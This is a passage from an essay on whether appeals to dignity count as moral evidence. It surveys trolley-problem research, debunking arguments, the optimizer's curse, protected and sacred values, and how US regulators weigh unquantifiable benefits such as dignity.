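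Finite weights avoid these problems, but only for people who accept that saving enough lives can justify breaching a constraint. So the main disagreement is about Tarsney's ten named victims. People who think it would be right to kill them to save 10,000 people can use finite weights to calculate expected value. Those who think it would be wrong have to say which step in the chain they reject, and so far nobody has found one that is easy to reject.

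The dispute between Lazar and Tenenbaum depends on whether a person's complaint is proportional to the risk they faced. A patient who faced a 10% chance of being used without consent may have twice the complaint of one who faced 5%, or both may have the same complaint because in each case the doctor didn't bother to check. If their complaints are the same, multiplying by the probability gives the wrong explanation even when it gives the right answer.

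## Whether appeals to dignity and meaning are evidence

When people consider Tarsney's ten named victims, they have little to go on except a strong sense that killing them would be right or wrong. Much of the case against the doctor also rests on such a sense. Someone who says that testing the drug would violate the patient's dignity usually made that judgment before thinking of any argument for it. Is the judgment evidence that the test is wrong, or does it only reflect how the speaker feels?

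A judgment is evidence that an act is wrong if people are more likely to make it when the act is wrong than when it isn't. Suppose someone senses a violation of dignity in 90% of the cases where an act is wrong, and in 30% of the cases where it isn't. If they start out 50% confident that an act is wrong, sensing a violation should raise their confidence to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3), or 75%. If they would sense one equally often either way, their confidence shouldn't change. Nobody can measure these rates directly, because that would require knowing independently which acts are wrong, so critics of such judgments look at what causes them.

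### The debunking argument

A debunking argument tries to undermine a belief by explaining why people would hold it whether or not it was true. The psychologist Joshua Greene and the utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer built theirs on two versions of the trolley case. In one, people can save five workers by switching a runaway trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one. In the other, they can save the five only by pushing a large stranger off a footbridge, so that his body stops the trolley. Most people approve of hitting the switch and disapprove of pushing the stranger, although each act costs one life and saves five. The argument runs roughly as follows:

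1. Judgments such as "you may not push him" come mainly from automatic emotional responses.
2. Those responses depend on whether the harm is "up close and personal".
3. Whether a harm is up close and personal makes no moral difference.
4. So these judgments deserve little trust.

Greene and Singer use evolution to explain the second premise. For most of human history, people could hurt each other only by hitting, pushing, strangling and the like, so humans developed an alarm against doing these things. They developed no such alarm against flipping a switch, because their ancestors could not kill that way. Singer asks why it should matter morally that a method of killing was available a million years ago.

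In *The Secret Joke of Kant's Soul*, Greene adds an account of where talk of rights comes from. He imagines a friend, Alice, who praises some of the men she dates for their wit and faults others for being self-absorbed. Her reasons sound sensible, but height predicts her verdicts: she has liked every man over six foot four and nobody shorter. Greene thinks philosophers who defend rights are like Alice. In his view, they feel a non-negotiable emotional alarm, and "he has a right" expresses that feeling very well. He calls the result "moral confabulation". He thinks adding up harms and benefits involves a milder emotion that gives each consideration some weight without dictating the answer.

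### What the trolley studies found

In 2001, Greene and his colleagues scanned the brains of two groups of nine people as they answered 50 to 60 questions each. Some questions were what the researchers called "personal" moral dilemmas, in which the act would seriously injure a particular person or group and would not merely redirect an existing threat. Others were impersonal moral dilemmas, and the rest had nothing to do with morality. A 2004 study included another 32 people. Personal dilemmas produced more activity in several brain areas associated with emotion, while impersonal dilemmas produced more in two areas associated with reasoning.

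The researchers also timed the answers, but Greene later accepted that these 2001 timings didn't support his theory. People who approved of a personal harm took 6.8 seconds on average and those who disapproved took 5.0, as one would expect if approving meant overriding an emotional reaction. Berker (2009) points out in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience* that the gap came from easy cases, such as pushing a hateful boss off a building, which almost everyone quickly rejected. Without those cases, there was no reliable difference.

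Greene and his colleagues tried again in 2008. Some participants had to watch a stream of digits and press a key whenever a 5 appeared while they considered a dilemma. This slowed down judgments in favour of sacrificing one person but not judgments against it, which fits the first premise. But it didn't make judgments in favour less common, and later experiments of this type have given the theory little support. Rehren (2024), in *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction*, pooled 68 results from 14,003 participants. The overall effect was in the direction that Greene's theory predicts but wasn't statistically significant. *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms* reports that researchers who put people under time pressure have found fewer judgments in favour of the sacrifice, more of them, or no change.

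Other evidence gives more support to the first premise. For example, patients with damage to a brain area involved in emotion approve of personal harms more often than other people do, though Berker notes that some of them also had damage to a reasoning area. Emotion probably plays some part in these judgments, but the claim that judgments against the sacrifice are emotional while judgments in favour of it are reasoned looks much weaker than it did in 2001.

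The second premise has held up better. In 2009, Greene and his colleagues gave separate groups four versions of the footbridge case:

| How the stranger ends up on the track | Share who approve |
|---|---|
| Pushed by hand | 31% |
| Pushed with a pole | 33% |
| Dropped through a trapdoor by a switch on the bridge | 59% |
| Dropped through a trapdoor by a switch elsewhere | 63% |

The important factor was whether the force came from the agent's own muscles, which Greene calls "personal force". Touching the stranger and distance from the stranger made almost no difference.

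The contrast between the switch and the footbridge is also widespread. According to *Beyond Trolleyology*, Bago and colleagues found it in all 45 countries they studied. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, collected 70,000 responses and found the same pattern in every country, although people in some countries accepted the sacrifice much more readily than people in others. If all humans inherited the same alarm, they would agree whether or not it was a good guide, so we can't count each country as independent confirmation that pushing is worse.

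### Does the science do any work?

Berker argues that the brain scans have no bearing on which moral judgments to trust. Critics who reject a judgment because it is emotional need a reason to think that emotions mislead people about morality. If they object that emotions are crude shortcuts, they need a way to tell when the shortcuts give wrong answers. Psychologists can identify mistakes about probability because they know the right answers, but the right answers in ethics are in dispute. And if an evolutionary origin discredits judgments about rights, it presumably also discredits judgments about welfare and arithmetic.

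Berker agrees with the third premise, that being up close makes no moral difference, but says that it comes from moral reflection rather than experiments. Anyone who accepts the premise and knows which features people are responding to can make the argument without mentioning the brain. Berker also doubts that people who believe in rights are responding to closeness. In a case devised by Frances Kamm, five people sit on a giant turntable in the trolley's path. A bystander can push the turntable to swing them clear, but it will crush someone standing beside it. This is a personal harm by Greene's original definition, yet Kamm thinks it is permissible. Greene has since admitted that the definition was wrong.

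In *Notes on "The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience" by Selim Berker*, which he describes as a work in progress, Greene (2010) replies with an example about juries. Research suggests that a defendant's race affects jurors' decisions in death penalty cases. To conclude that some of these decisions are unfair, we also have to assume that race ought to be irrelevant, which no experiment can establish. The research still helps support the conclusion, and Greene thinks it would be absurd to deny this. Nearly everyone agrees that muscular force is morally irrelevant too, so the finding that it affects people's moral judgments is a reason to doubt those judgments. He adds that the brain scans were never essential, since they are only one kind of support for a psychological theory.

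Greene is right in this exchange, but his conclusion is modest. He says in the notes that these judgments are "at least somewhat unreliable", and his own figures suggest how unreliable. Removing both force and distance lowers disapproval from 69% to 37%, so more than half of it remains. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman had academics rate similar acts from 1, extremely good, to 7, extremely bad. Pushing someone into the path of a runaway boxcar averaged 5.3, dropping them into its path with a lever 4.5, and diverting the boxcar towards them 3.7. So about half the gap between pushing and diverting comes from the push. The other half separates two acts done with a lever, which differ most obviously in that one uses a person's body to stop the boxcar. That is much closer to what the doctor did wrong, and few people who believe in dignity would agree that it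 is irrelevant.

Appeals to dignity are also common when harm is inflicted impersonally, without physical contact. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, for example, invoked dignity in objecting to shooting down an airliner with a missile.

Greene's remaining argument is that personal force doesn't distort consequentialists' judgments, because they consider only how many people die. But this shows only that they ignore one irrelevant feature. Berker's point is that they may also be ignoring features that matter, such as whose body is being used and whether that person agreed.

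### Philosophers and the order of the questions

In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) found that the order in which philosophers read a pair of cases affected their judgments about as much as it affected other people's. For a larger study, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, they questioned 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects.

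Among all participants, 24% rated pushing and diverting as equally good or bad if they read the diverting case first, and 45% did so if they read the pushing case first. Philosophy professors who specialised in ethics did no better, at 26% and 56%, though their figures also include the version with a lever-operated drop. Schwitzgebel and Cushman told half the participants to consider other ways of describing each case and made them wait 15 seconds before answering, but this didn't shrink the order effect. The effect was also no smaller among philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion on the trolley problem. According to Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021), researchers have since confirmed order effects in philosophers.

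The permissive judgment was the less stable one, so this result isn't bad news for dignity in particular. The average rating for diverting the boxcar rose from 3.2 to 4.2 when people had just read about a worse-sounding case, while the rating for pushing moved only from 5.5 to 5.2. People seem fairly sure that they dislike pushing, but much less sure that it is fine to kill one person by diverting a threat from five.

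Stating the options in numbers did not stop the wording from affecting the philosophers' choices. The participants also chose between a safe and a risky rescue programme, much as in Yudkowsky's example. In one version, the safe programme would save 200 people out of 800, and the risky one had a 1/4 chance of saving everybody and would otherwise save nobody, so both would save 200 in expectation. When the options were described by how many people would be saved, 32% of the philosophers chose the risky programme, compared with 79% when they were described by how many would die. Some readers may take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, which would make the switch less foolish, but philosophers who claimed expertise on this effect seemed no better at resisting it.

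These results are a good reason not to rely much on anyone's first reaction to a single case, whether it concerns a right or a gamble. But they don't make every such judgment worthless. The effect on the rating for pushing was real but small, and an average of 5.2 still means people thought pushing was bad.

### The wisdom of repugnance

Some writers think strong reactions deserve more trust. The best-known is the bioethicist Leon Kass. In "The Wisdom of Repugnance", a 1997 article against human cloning, he argued that in crucial cases repugnance is "the emotional expression of deep wisdom". He asked whether anyone could fully explain the horror of incest between a father and daughter, or of eating human flesh, and whether failing to explain the horror would make it suspect. Kass granted that revulsion isn't an argument and that people now accept some things that once revolted them. But he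 thought anyone who dismisses a deep and widespread revulsion should have to justify doing so.

Kass is right that people often know more than they can say. An experienced nurse may sense that a patient is being bullied into an operation before she can point to any sign of it. The philosopher Peter Railton has defended moral intuition in general against the charge that it is merely fast and automatic, and Greene (2017) agrees with him that progress in moral philosophy depends on understanding the mechanisms behind intuition. The nurse's sense is some evidence because she has seen many patients and sometimes found out later whether she was right, but nobody in 1997 had such experience of human cloning.

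Greene also uses incest as an example, but he draws the opposite lesson. A half-brother and half-sister in Britain met as adults and fell in love. Greene supposes that both have been sterilised. If people are repelled by incest because it tended to produce children with genetic diseases, the reason for their repulsion doesn't seem to apply to this couple. Greene concludes that critics need some reason besides the feeling, not that the relationship must be acceptable. In Kass's case they have one, since a father has power over his daughter and a duty to protect her. The horror at that case is well founded, but easier to explain than Kass suggested.

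The philosopher Martha Nussbaum made the most influential criticism of relying on disgust, in *Hiding from Humanity* (2004). She argued that disgust is about contamination and expresses people's discomfort at having animal bodies that leak and decay. Majorities have repeatedly projected this discomfort onto groups they wanted to keep down, including Jews, women, gay men and members of lower castes, and they were as sure of their disgust as Kass was of his at cloning. She thought indignation was a better guide because it involves the belief that somebody has been wronged, and other people can ask who was wronged and how.

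Her distinction between disgust and indignation supports the patient's objection in the consent case. A test in a clean room with a gentle nurse need not disgust anyone. The patient who wakes up and objects is indignant, and others can check the complaint by finding out whether anyone asked for permission. Indignation can be misplaced, as duellists' indignation about insults shows. But the patient can say what the wrong was without needing anyone else to feel disgust.

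### Deciding which judgments to keep

Most moral philosophers trust some intuitions but not others, using a method that John Rawls named reflective equilibrium. They go back and forth between judgments about cases and general principles, revising whichever seems less secure until they fit together. Someone might start with the principle that doctors may never treat a patient without consent. That would forbid emergency surgery on unconscious accident victims, so they narrow the principle to cover only treatment for other people's benefit. The narrower principle still forbids the drug test, and it also counts against some things they had never questioned, such as letting students practise on anaesthetised patients who haven't been asked.

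Singer has long objected that this method treats intuitions as data when many of them may be prejudices. Folke Tersman replies, as Berker describes, that a "wide" version of the method also takes in scientific findings. If experiments show that muscular force is distorting a judgment, that is a reason to revise it. This is a good answer, but even with more science, a consequentialist and a believer in rights can each make their own views fit together perfectly and still disagree about the doctor, because they began with different judgments that they were unwilling to give up.

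In "Revisionary Intuitionism" (2008), Michael Huemer proposed narrowing the starting points by giving most weight to abstract, formal intuitions, such as that "better than" is transitive. Emotion and culture are unlikely to distort these intuitions, but have much more influence on reactions to vivid cases. Rules of intermediate generality, such as "killing is always wrong", tend to be hasty generalisations from familiar examples.

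The evidence that general principles are steadier is mixed. In their 2012 study, Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that the order of the cases changed how many philosophers accepted the doctrine of double effect, the view that it is worse to kill someone as a means than as a side effect. With one order 62% accepted it, and with the other 46% did. In the later study the figures were 59% and 62%, so the effect had vanished. That doctrine is less abstract than the principles Huemer favours, however. An abstract principle can also seem obvious and still be false. Mathematicians found it obvious that every condition defines a set until Bertrand Russell derived a contradiction from it.

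The bigger difficulty is that formal principles imply very little about what matters. Someone can rank options transitively while caring about consent more than anything else, or not at all. Huemer's proposal can show that a defence of dignity is incoherent, as the problem of the two skiers did for fixed risk limits, but people still have to rely on less formal intuitions to judge that lives or consent matter.

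### The best-looking option usually disappoints

Calculations deserve the same scrutiny. Even an honest, unbiased estimator will tend to overrate whatever they choose, as Luke Muehlhauser explains in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. Suppose a hospital could test any one of ten drugs, and each test would save 5 lives in expectation. The hospital's estimates are right on average, but each has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 lives. If the hospital picks the drug with the highest estimate, it will pick the one it has overestimated most. On average, that drug's estimate will be about 20 lives, four times the true figure.

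A real doctor who had arrived at a figure of 19.9 would need to know how many other drugs they had considered first.

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2011 that people shouldn't take such estimates literally. They should combine each one with what they knew beforehand about projects of that kind. If both the prior expectations and the errors follow a bell curve, and the average project achieves nothing, the corrected value is:

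corrected value = estimate × s² / (s² + e²)

Here *s* is the spread of such projects' true values, and *e* is the spread of the errors. Suppose *s* is 1, *e* is 3, and someone estimates a project's value at 10. The corrected value is 10 × 1 / (1 + 9) = 1. A careful estimate of 4 for another project, with an error spread of 1, would be corrected to 2, so the project with the lower estimate is the better choice.

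Extreme estimates should be discounted even more if their errors grow with their size. If *e* is as large as the estimate itself, an estimate of 10 shrinks to about 0.1, and an estimate of 100 to about 0.01. This explains why it can be sensible to ignore a stranger who promises an astronomical reward for a small payment. It may also explain some of the unease people feel about sacrificing a patient for a speculative benefit. They may call the act undignified partly because they sense that the estimated benefit is too high.

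If the doctor's estimate were as uncertain as the one in Karnofsky's example, 19.9 lives would shrink to about 2. A consequentialist would still run the test, because the result is positive. But someone who gave the missing consent a weight of 5 lives should now refuse the test, though they would have accepted it at 19.9.

The correction needs a figure for *s*, and it is often unclear where to get one. If *s* were 3 in the first example instead of 1, the corrected value would be 5. Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) calls proposals like Karnofsky's "wrong-way reductions" because they replace a messy problem with a tidy one that is no easier to solve. This criticism is weaker for medicines, where there are records of how thousands of earlier drugs turned out, than for projects that are the first of their kind.

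### Consequences nobody can foresee

A record of earlier drugs would not help anyone predict effects centuries away. The philosopher James Lenman imagined a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman whose distant descendant is Adolf Hitler. Almost any act that affects who is born may have effects this large, and the person acting has no idea what they will be.

Hilary Greaves thinks this needn't worry us when we have no more reason to expect distant harms than distant benefits. Helping someone across the road might lead to a tyrant's birth, but so might not helping, and the two possibilities cancel. Her cases of complex cluelessness are harder, because the reasons on the two sides don't cancel. The doctor's test might cause a scandal that delays other research, or one that leads to better protection for patients. If a delay would lead to 100,000 deaths, and its chance is 0.02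 percentage points higher than the doctor assumed, that is enough to cancel the whole gain of 19.9 lives, and nobody can estimate the political effects of a scandal that precisely.

The doctor knows that the patient hasn't consented, even without knowing what the consequences will be. That is enough to decide on grounds of dignity if consent sets an absolute limit, but a threshold deontologist still has to know how much good is at stake. Not knowing the consequences is no reason to think that they don't matter.

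Even with perfect foresight, the calculation would depend on moral judgments. The doctor's figure of 19.9 depends on the assumptions that every life counts equally, that a death caused by the doctor counts the same as a death from disease, and that nothing but lives counts. People accept these assumptions because they seem right on reflection, and others accept that the patient must be asked for the same reason. Singer hopes to separate moral judgments that have a rational basis from those that we owe to evolution and culture. Berker calls this a false dichotomy, since evolution also gave people the ability to do mathematics. If a natural origin were enough to discredit a moral judgment, it would also discredit the judgments on which the calculation depends.

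### Testing an appeal to dignity

Some appeals to dignity are much better evidence than others, and four questions help to tell them apart.

Other people can assess an appeal to dignity or meaning when it names a reason, such as "Nobody asked the patient, who will bear the risk." Someone who says only "It's just degrading" may also be responding to something real, as the nurse was with her hunch, but the remark is a reason to look for what that is before drawing a conclusion.

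One way to test an appeal to dignity is to reword the case. When a doctor tests a drug on an unconscious patient, critics could call it "using a helpless patient as a guinea pig", and the doctor could call it "giving an unconscious patient a promising new drug". Someone who objects only to the first description is objecting to the words. People can also test their objection by considering the cases in a different order, or by imagining that the doctor starts the drug from another room by pressing a button. The patient would have the same complaint if the doctor used the button, so an objection that fades in that version was probably a reaction to personal force, meaning the doctor's direct physical action on the patient.

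One test of an appeal to dignity is whether the people making it treat like cases alike. A hospital that forbids the drug test on grounds of dignity, because patients have not consented, but lets students practise on anaesthetised patients without asking, has to explain the difference. It could reply that practice examinations carry less risk, but that would not answer its own objection, which was about consent.

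We can examine an objection that a test violates a patient's dignity by asking what would count against it. Suppose it turns out that the patient signed a form last month agreeing to this exact test. If the objector drops the objection, lack of consent was their reason. If they still object, they had another reason and should say what it is. If nothing would change their mind, they haven't explained what they mean by dignity.

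We should ask the same questions about a calculation. The doctor should be able to say what each figure stands for, reach the same answer whether the outcomes are described as deaths or as lives saved, give a life the same value from one case to the next, and say what evidence would lower the 2%.

An appeal can pass all four tests and still be mistaken. A thoughtful duellist could have named honour as his reason, applied it consistently and withdrawn the challenge if he learned that the insult never happened. But he couldn't have shown that honour was worth dying for. Passing the tests means that an appeal rests on the feature it names and not on the wording or some unnoticed influence. It leaves open whether that feature matters morally.

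Experiments could settle part of the dispute about dignity. Researchers could describe the drug test to thousands of people, separately varying whether the patient consented, whether the doctor injects the drug by hand, and how the question is worded. If disapproval depended mostly on the injection by hand and the wording, the debunkers would be right about this case, and the patient's defenders would need a new argument. If it depended mostly on consent, Greene's argument would not apply to this case unless he showed that consent is as irrelevant as muscular force. Another experiment couldn't show that. He would need a moral argument that the 1,000 have a claim on the patient's body, which the patient could dispute.

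## How people choose when only some considerations have numbers

Someone whose objection passes all four tests may still give it too little weight when the other considerations are expressed in numbers. The doctor has figures for the lives at stake but none for the patient's lack of consent, and could easily forget it while studying the figures. Psychologists have found that people often do something like this, but that some refuse to look at the figures at all.

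### Numbers crowd out what has none

In *Does counting change what counts?*, Linda Chang (not the philosopher Ruth Chang), Kirgios and colleagues (2024) ran 21 preregistered experiments with more than 23,000 participants. Participants typically chose between two options, each better in one respect. The researchers randomly chose which respect to present as a number and which to present in words, symbols or bars.

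In one experiment, 1,000 people chose between a five-star hotel at $400 a night and a three-star hotel at $100. Some saw the ratings as numbers and the prices as rows of cash symbols, each worth about $100. The others saw the prices as numbers and the ratings as stars. The five-star hotel got 51.6% of the choices when the ratings were numbers, but only 33.0% when the prices were numbers. Both groups had the same options, so nearly one person in five would have chosen differently with the other display.

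Perhaps the gap between $100 and $400 just looks bigger than the gap between one symbol and four. To address this kind of worry, the researchers gave participants in another experiment a key that translated the words into numbers, such as "almost certain = 95%". These participants imagined choosing which of two software engineers to promote, one likelier to advance through the ranks and the other likelier to stay with the company.

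| What participants saw as a number | Share who promoted the engineer likelier to advance |
|---|---|
| Chance of advancing only | 44.2% |
| Neither | 32.7% |
| Both | 27.9% |
| Chance of staying only | 21.8% |

People chose much the same way when everything was in words ("neither") as when everything was in figures ("both"), and the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Mixing words and figures shifted their choices.

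The effect also appeared when the choices had real consequences. In a hiring task, participants picked a worker and earned five cents for each trivia question that worker answered correctly. They saw each worker's scores on a maths game and a game about judging angles. The candidate with the better maths score was chosen 66.5% of the time when the maths scores were shown as numbers and 54.5% of the time when the angles scores were shown as numbers. In another experiment, 701 people each chose which of two environmental charities would receive a dollar. The charity with the better score for finance and accountability was chosen 56.7% of the time when that score was shown as a number and 41.4% of the time when the score for culture and community was shown as a number. A version on social media attracted 236 people instead of the intended 1,000. Its result was in the same direction but fell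 just short of statistical significance.

Chang and colleagues think people lean on numbers because numbers are easy to compare. When they replaced scores such as 75/100 with awkward equivalents such as 51/68, the advantage of the numbered attribute disappeared and even reversed slightly. People didn't seem to be misreading the bars. In a supplementary experiment, 77.6% of participants correctly saw that the two options differed by the same amount on both attributes.

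The effect was stronger for people who felt more confident with numbers. Among 602 American adults choosing between the charities, each extra point on a six-point scale of comfort with numbers widened the gap by about ten percentage points. Actual skill with numbers made no clear difference. The people most comfortable calculating expected value may therefore be the most likely to neglect whatever the calculation leaves out.

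Most of these choices were about hotels, restaurants, cars, interns and conference venues, not moral questions, and nobody's rights were at stake even in the charity experiments. The researchers suggest that the effect might vanish or reverse in ethical choices, where people may find it distasteful to rely on numbers. All 21 experiments come from a single team.

### Refusing to trade

In *Protected Values*, Baron and Spranca (1997) used the term "protected values" for values that people resist trading for others, especially for money. They proposed that such values come from rules about action, so that people care about their own part in a transaction as well as its results. In *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, Baron and Leshner (2000) give the example of people who say they shouldn't buy shares in a company that destroys forests, even if their purchase would have no effect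 on any forest. Such a rule is very close to what philosophers call a constraint.

Baron and Leshner read 13 situations to 50 students and asked whether each would be acceptable if the benefits were great enough or would never be acceptable. The students answered "never" 57% of the time, and 64% of them gave that answer about doctors removing dying patients' organs without consent.

People also judge others for considering such trades. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) told 228 participants about a hospital director who could save a five-year-old boy with a liver transplant. In one version, the transplant would cost $1 million that the hospital could otherwise spend on needs such as equipment and salaries. The researchers call this a taboo trade-off because it sets something sacred against money. In the other version, two boys needed the only liver,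 which the researchers call a tragic trade-off.

Participants' outrage at Robert averaged 5.7 on a seven-point scale if he thought for a long time and then kept the money, but only 1.5 if he saved Johnny at once. If he saved Johnny after long thought, it averaged 3.4, although he had done what they wanted. In the tragic version, participants were less outraged when he thought for a long time (3.2) than when he decided quickly (4.4). So a doctor who carefully calculated how many lives consent was worth, and then refused to run the test, might still offend people by having made the calculation.

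What counts as taboo depends on who is judging. In an earlier experiment, Tetlock and colleagues asked 127 students from campus political groups about buying and selling things such as organs, votes and adoption rights. Outrage at these trades averaged 4.5, compared with 2.7 for ordinary purchases, but the 12 libertarians expressed little outrage.

People's reactions also depend on how the trade-off is described. Robert's million dollars might buy equipment that saves other children, and mentioning those children would make the choice sound tragic instead of taboo. Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, reports that people often go along with a trade-off once somebody redescribes it as tragic or routine. The new description can be a trick, but if the money really would save other children, leaving them out is misleading too.

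### Money and symbolic concessions

*Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (Ginges, Atran and colleagues, 2007) surveyed 601 Jewish Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, about half of whom identified with Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It classed people as absolutists if they would never accept a certain compromise, however much it benefited their people. 46% of the settlers were absolutists about giving up land, and more than 80% of the refugees about their right to return to what is now Israel. Among the students, 54% treated both that right and Jerusalem as sacred.

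Each participant responded to one of three versions of a hypothetical peace deal, chosen at random. In one set of deals for settlers, the basic version had Israel give up 99% of the West Bank, take in no refugees, and exist beside a Palestinian state. The second added $1 billion a year from the United States for 100 years. The third had no money, but the Palestinians would give up their claim to a right of return, which is sacred to them. Since Israel wasn't going to take in refugees anyway, this concession was meant to change nothing in practice.

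Material incentives softened opposition among people who disliked the deal but weren't absolutists. Among absolutists, they increased anger and support for violent opposition. Symbolic concessions cut the odds that an absolutist settler would strongly support violence by three quarters, and roughly halved the odds that an absolutist student would feel intense anger and disgust. (If 40% of these students would have been intensely angry at the basic deal, about 26% would be after the concession, not 20%, because the odds were halved rather than the percentage.) The concessions didn't make people more confident that a deal would work, so better prospects for peace can't easily explain the change.

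Ginges and colleagues call it irrational for absolutists to react worse to a peace deal when money is added, because the deal with money contains everything in the basic deal and more. This assumes that the money changes nothing else. Someone may see giving up sacred land for peace as a sacrifice, but giving it up for peace and $100 billion as a sale. If acts can matter for what they express, an absolutist can coherently prefer the deal without money. Supporting violence because money was added is harder to defend.

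The deals were hypothetical, and most of the supporting evidence comes from the same group of researchers. In an article for the Library of Social Science (2016), Scott Atran describes similar work by the team with Indonesians, Indians, Afghans and Iranians. *Revealing the zone of possible agreement between parties in conflict* gives a more hopeful picture of the same conflict. It used representative samples of Israelis and Palestinians to compare 256 possible deals, and found 55 that both groups preferred to the status quo. The most popular deals combined practical benefits, such as freedom of movement, with symbolic terms, such as recognising Israel as the nation state of the Jewish people. Both results can be true, since a group can favour a deal overall while its absolutists are furious about it.

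### How absolute are the absolutes?

Baron and Leshner suspected that many people say "never" without thinking about it for long. After their 50 students answered, the interviewer asked them to imagine benefits great enough to justify each thing they had ruled out. The students managed this for 53% of their "never" answers but changed only 10% of them.

The effect was larger in a later experiment with 63 people. Among participants who had to look for exceptions to half of the items, the share of "never" answers on those items fell from 48% to 34%. On the other half, it went from 46% to 47%. Even so, across the whole experiment, people kept 34 of the 51 absolute answers they had to reconsider.

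People also held less firmly to absolute prohibitions when the risk of harm was small. Baron and Leshner asked 49 people to imagine regulating a genetically engineered wheat that might cause harms such as killing a few of the people who ate it or wiping out a wild species. Some said a particular harm was unacceptable if there was any chance of it, or even if there was none. In those cases, they still approved the wheat 43% of the time when the benefit was certain and the chance of harm was 1 in 10 million, compared with 7.5% when the chance of harm was 1 in 10. The researchers suggest that people may treat a very low probability as zero, much as some defenders of absolute constraints recommend.

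They conclude that protected values are "strong opinions, weakly held". That seems fair for some of their participants, but they challenged only the people who rejected trade-offs. If they had asked the people who accepted a trade-off to imagine a case in which it would be monstrous, some of them might have changed their answers too. Some participants may also have given way because the question was leading. And a person who admits one exception may still believe in a constraint that can be overridden only when the stakes are very high.

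Attempts to repeat the wider findings on protected values have had mixed results. Earlier studies suggested that people with such values care less about quantity, so that destroying a large forest seems no worse to them than destroying a small one. Bartels and Medin (2007), in *Are Morally Motivated Decision Makers Insensitive to the Consequences of Their Choices?*, found this again using one measure of preferences, but results from a second measure led them to question it. Tanner and Medin (2004), in *Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects*, found that protected values were associated more with duties to act than with prohibitions. They also found that describing outcomes as gains or losses swayed other people but not those with strong protected values. This suggests that people who refuse to trade are less swayed by wording than the philosophers who switched rescue programmes.

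### Laying out a decision

One precaution suggested by the promotion experiment is to describe all the considerations in the same format. The doctor could write the case out once in figures and once in words, such as "a small chance of saving many people, at some risk to one patient who hasn't agreed". If the two versions lead to different decisions, the format is probably influencing the choice. The doctor still needs the figures, because chances of 2% and 0.002% are both "small", but at 0.002% the test would be expected to lose more lives than it saved.

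Consent is harder to put into figures. The doctor can note that the missing consent would have to outweigh 19.9 lives, which puts consent in the same column as the lives without inventing a value for it. Someone who treats consent as a limit would instead write "not without permission" above the figures. Leaving the space blank is the worst choice, because anyone who adds up the column will then give consent a weight of zero.

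It also makes sense to question everyone equally. If a colleague says that no benefit could justify the test, the doctor can ask whether saving a million lives would. The doctor can also ask a colleague who says that 19.9 settles the matter whether it still would if the drug were certain to kill the patient.

These are ways to avoid choosing by accident, but they don't tell the doctor what to choose. How people choose doesn't show how they should choose, just as the audience votes on *Terror* don't show whether the pilot did right. The hiring task had a correct answer. Maths scores predicted trivia scores better than angles scores did, so people earned slightly more when the maths scores were given as numbers, and 6% less when the angles scores were. We have no such answer for how much consent should matter, so if people care less about it once the lives are given as numbers, they may be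 neglecting it, or they may have given it too much weight before.

### Testing the effect on dignity

Researchers could adapt the promotion experiment to test whether people give dignity less weight when other considerations are expressed in numbers. Participants would choose between two hospital research plans, one that would save more lives and one that would treat patients with more respect. A panel of former patients would rate each plan for respect from 0 to 100. One group would see both the lives saved and the respect ratings as numbers, a second would see both in words, a third would see only the lives as numbers, and a fourth would see only the ratings as numbers. Everyone would get a key linking the words to the numbers. With 500 people in each group, as in the original, the researchers would probably detect a difference of ten percentage points.

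If people give more weight to whatever has a number, they should choose the respectful plan least often when only the lives are given as numbers and most often when only the respect ratings are. If people are put off by numbers in moral choices, the order should be reversed. Comparing the all-numbers group with the all-words group would show whether scoring respect changes how much people care about it. The researchers should also ask participants beforehand whether any number of lives could justify treating patients with less respect, because those who say "never" may react to a dignity score as the absolutists did to the money.

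## How regulators weigh dignity against monetary costs

Since 1993, Executive Order 12866 has required US government agencies to judge that a regulation's benefits justify its costs before adopting it. In January 2011, President Obama added Executive Order 13563, which lets agencies "consider (and discuss qualitatively)" values that are difficult or impossible to quantify, including human dignity. The order doesn't define dignity, so an agency may use the word to mean a person's status or just respectful treatment.

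The agencies' problem is easier than the doctor's in one respect, because they mostly decide how much to spend on preventing indignities, not whether to inflict one. Someone who thinks consent sets an absolute limit can still ask how many inspectors a government should hire to enforce that limit.

Both orders appear to be in force in late 2026. *Pending EO 12866 Regulatory Review*, a list kept by the White House's Office of Management and Budget, includes a proposed child support rule that arrived for review under the 1993 order on 2 December 2026. The White House's *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* (2025) sets out what independent agencies must do under the 1993 order.

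The detailed instructions are in Circular A-4, which dates from 2003. OMB issued a new version in November 2023, which applied to proposed rules from March 2024, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (2023). In January 2025, President Trump ordered OMB to revoke the new version and reinstate the old one (Executive Order 14192). Robinson's *Guidance Is Not Enough* also treats the 2023 version as rescinded, so the 2003 text seems to apply again. Under that text, agencies should use break-even analysis when benefits they can't quantify are likely to be important.

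### Putting a price on dignity

Agencies usually price a benefit by estimating how much people would pay for it. Sunstein (2014) explains in *The Limits of Quantification* how this works for risks to life. If people will pay at most $90 each to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk of death, then 100,000 of them would together pay $9 million to prevent one expected death. Agencies use such a figure as the value of a "statistical life".

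Sunstein, who ran the White House office that reviews regulations from 2009 to 2012, supposes that people in wheelchairs would each pay $200 a year to use public bathrooms without help. Hardly anyone would want the government to provide access and then bill people in wheelchairs $200. It is less obvious whether an agency should value the benefit at $200 a person.

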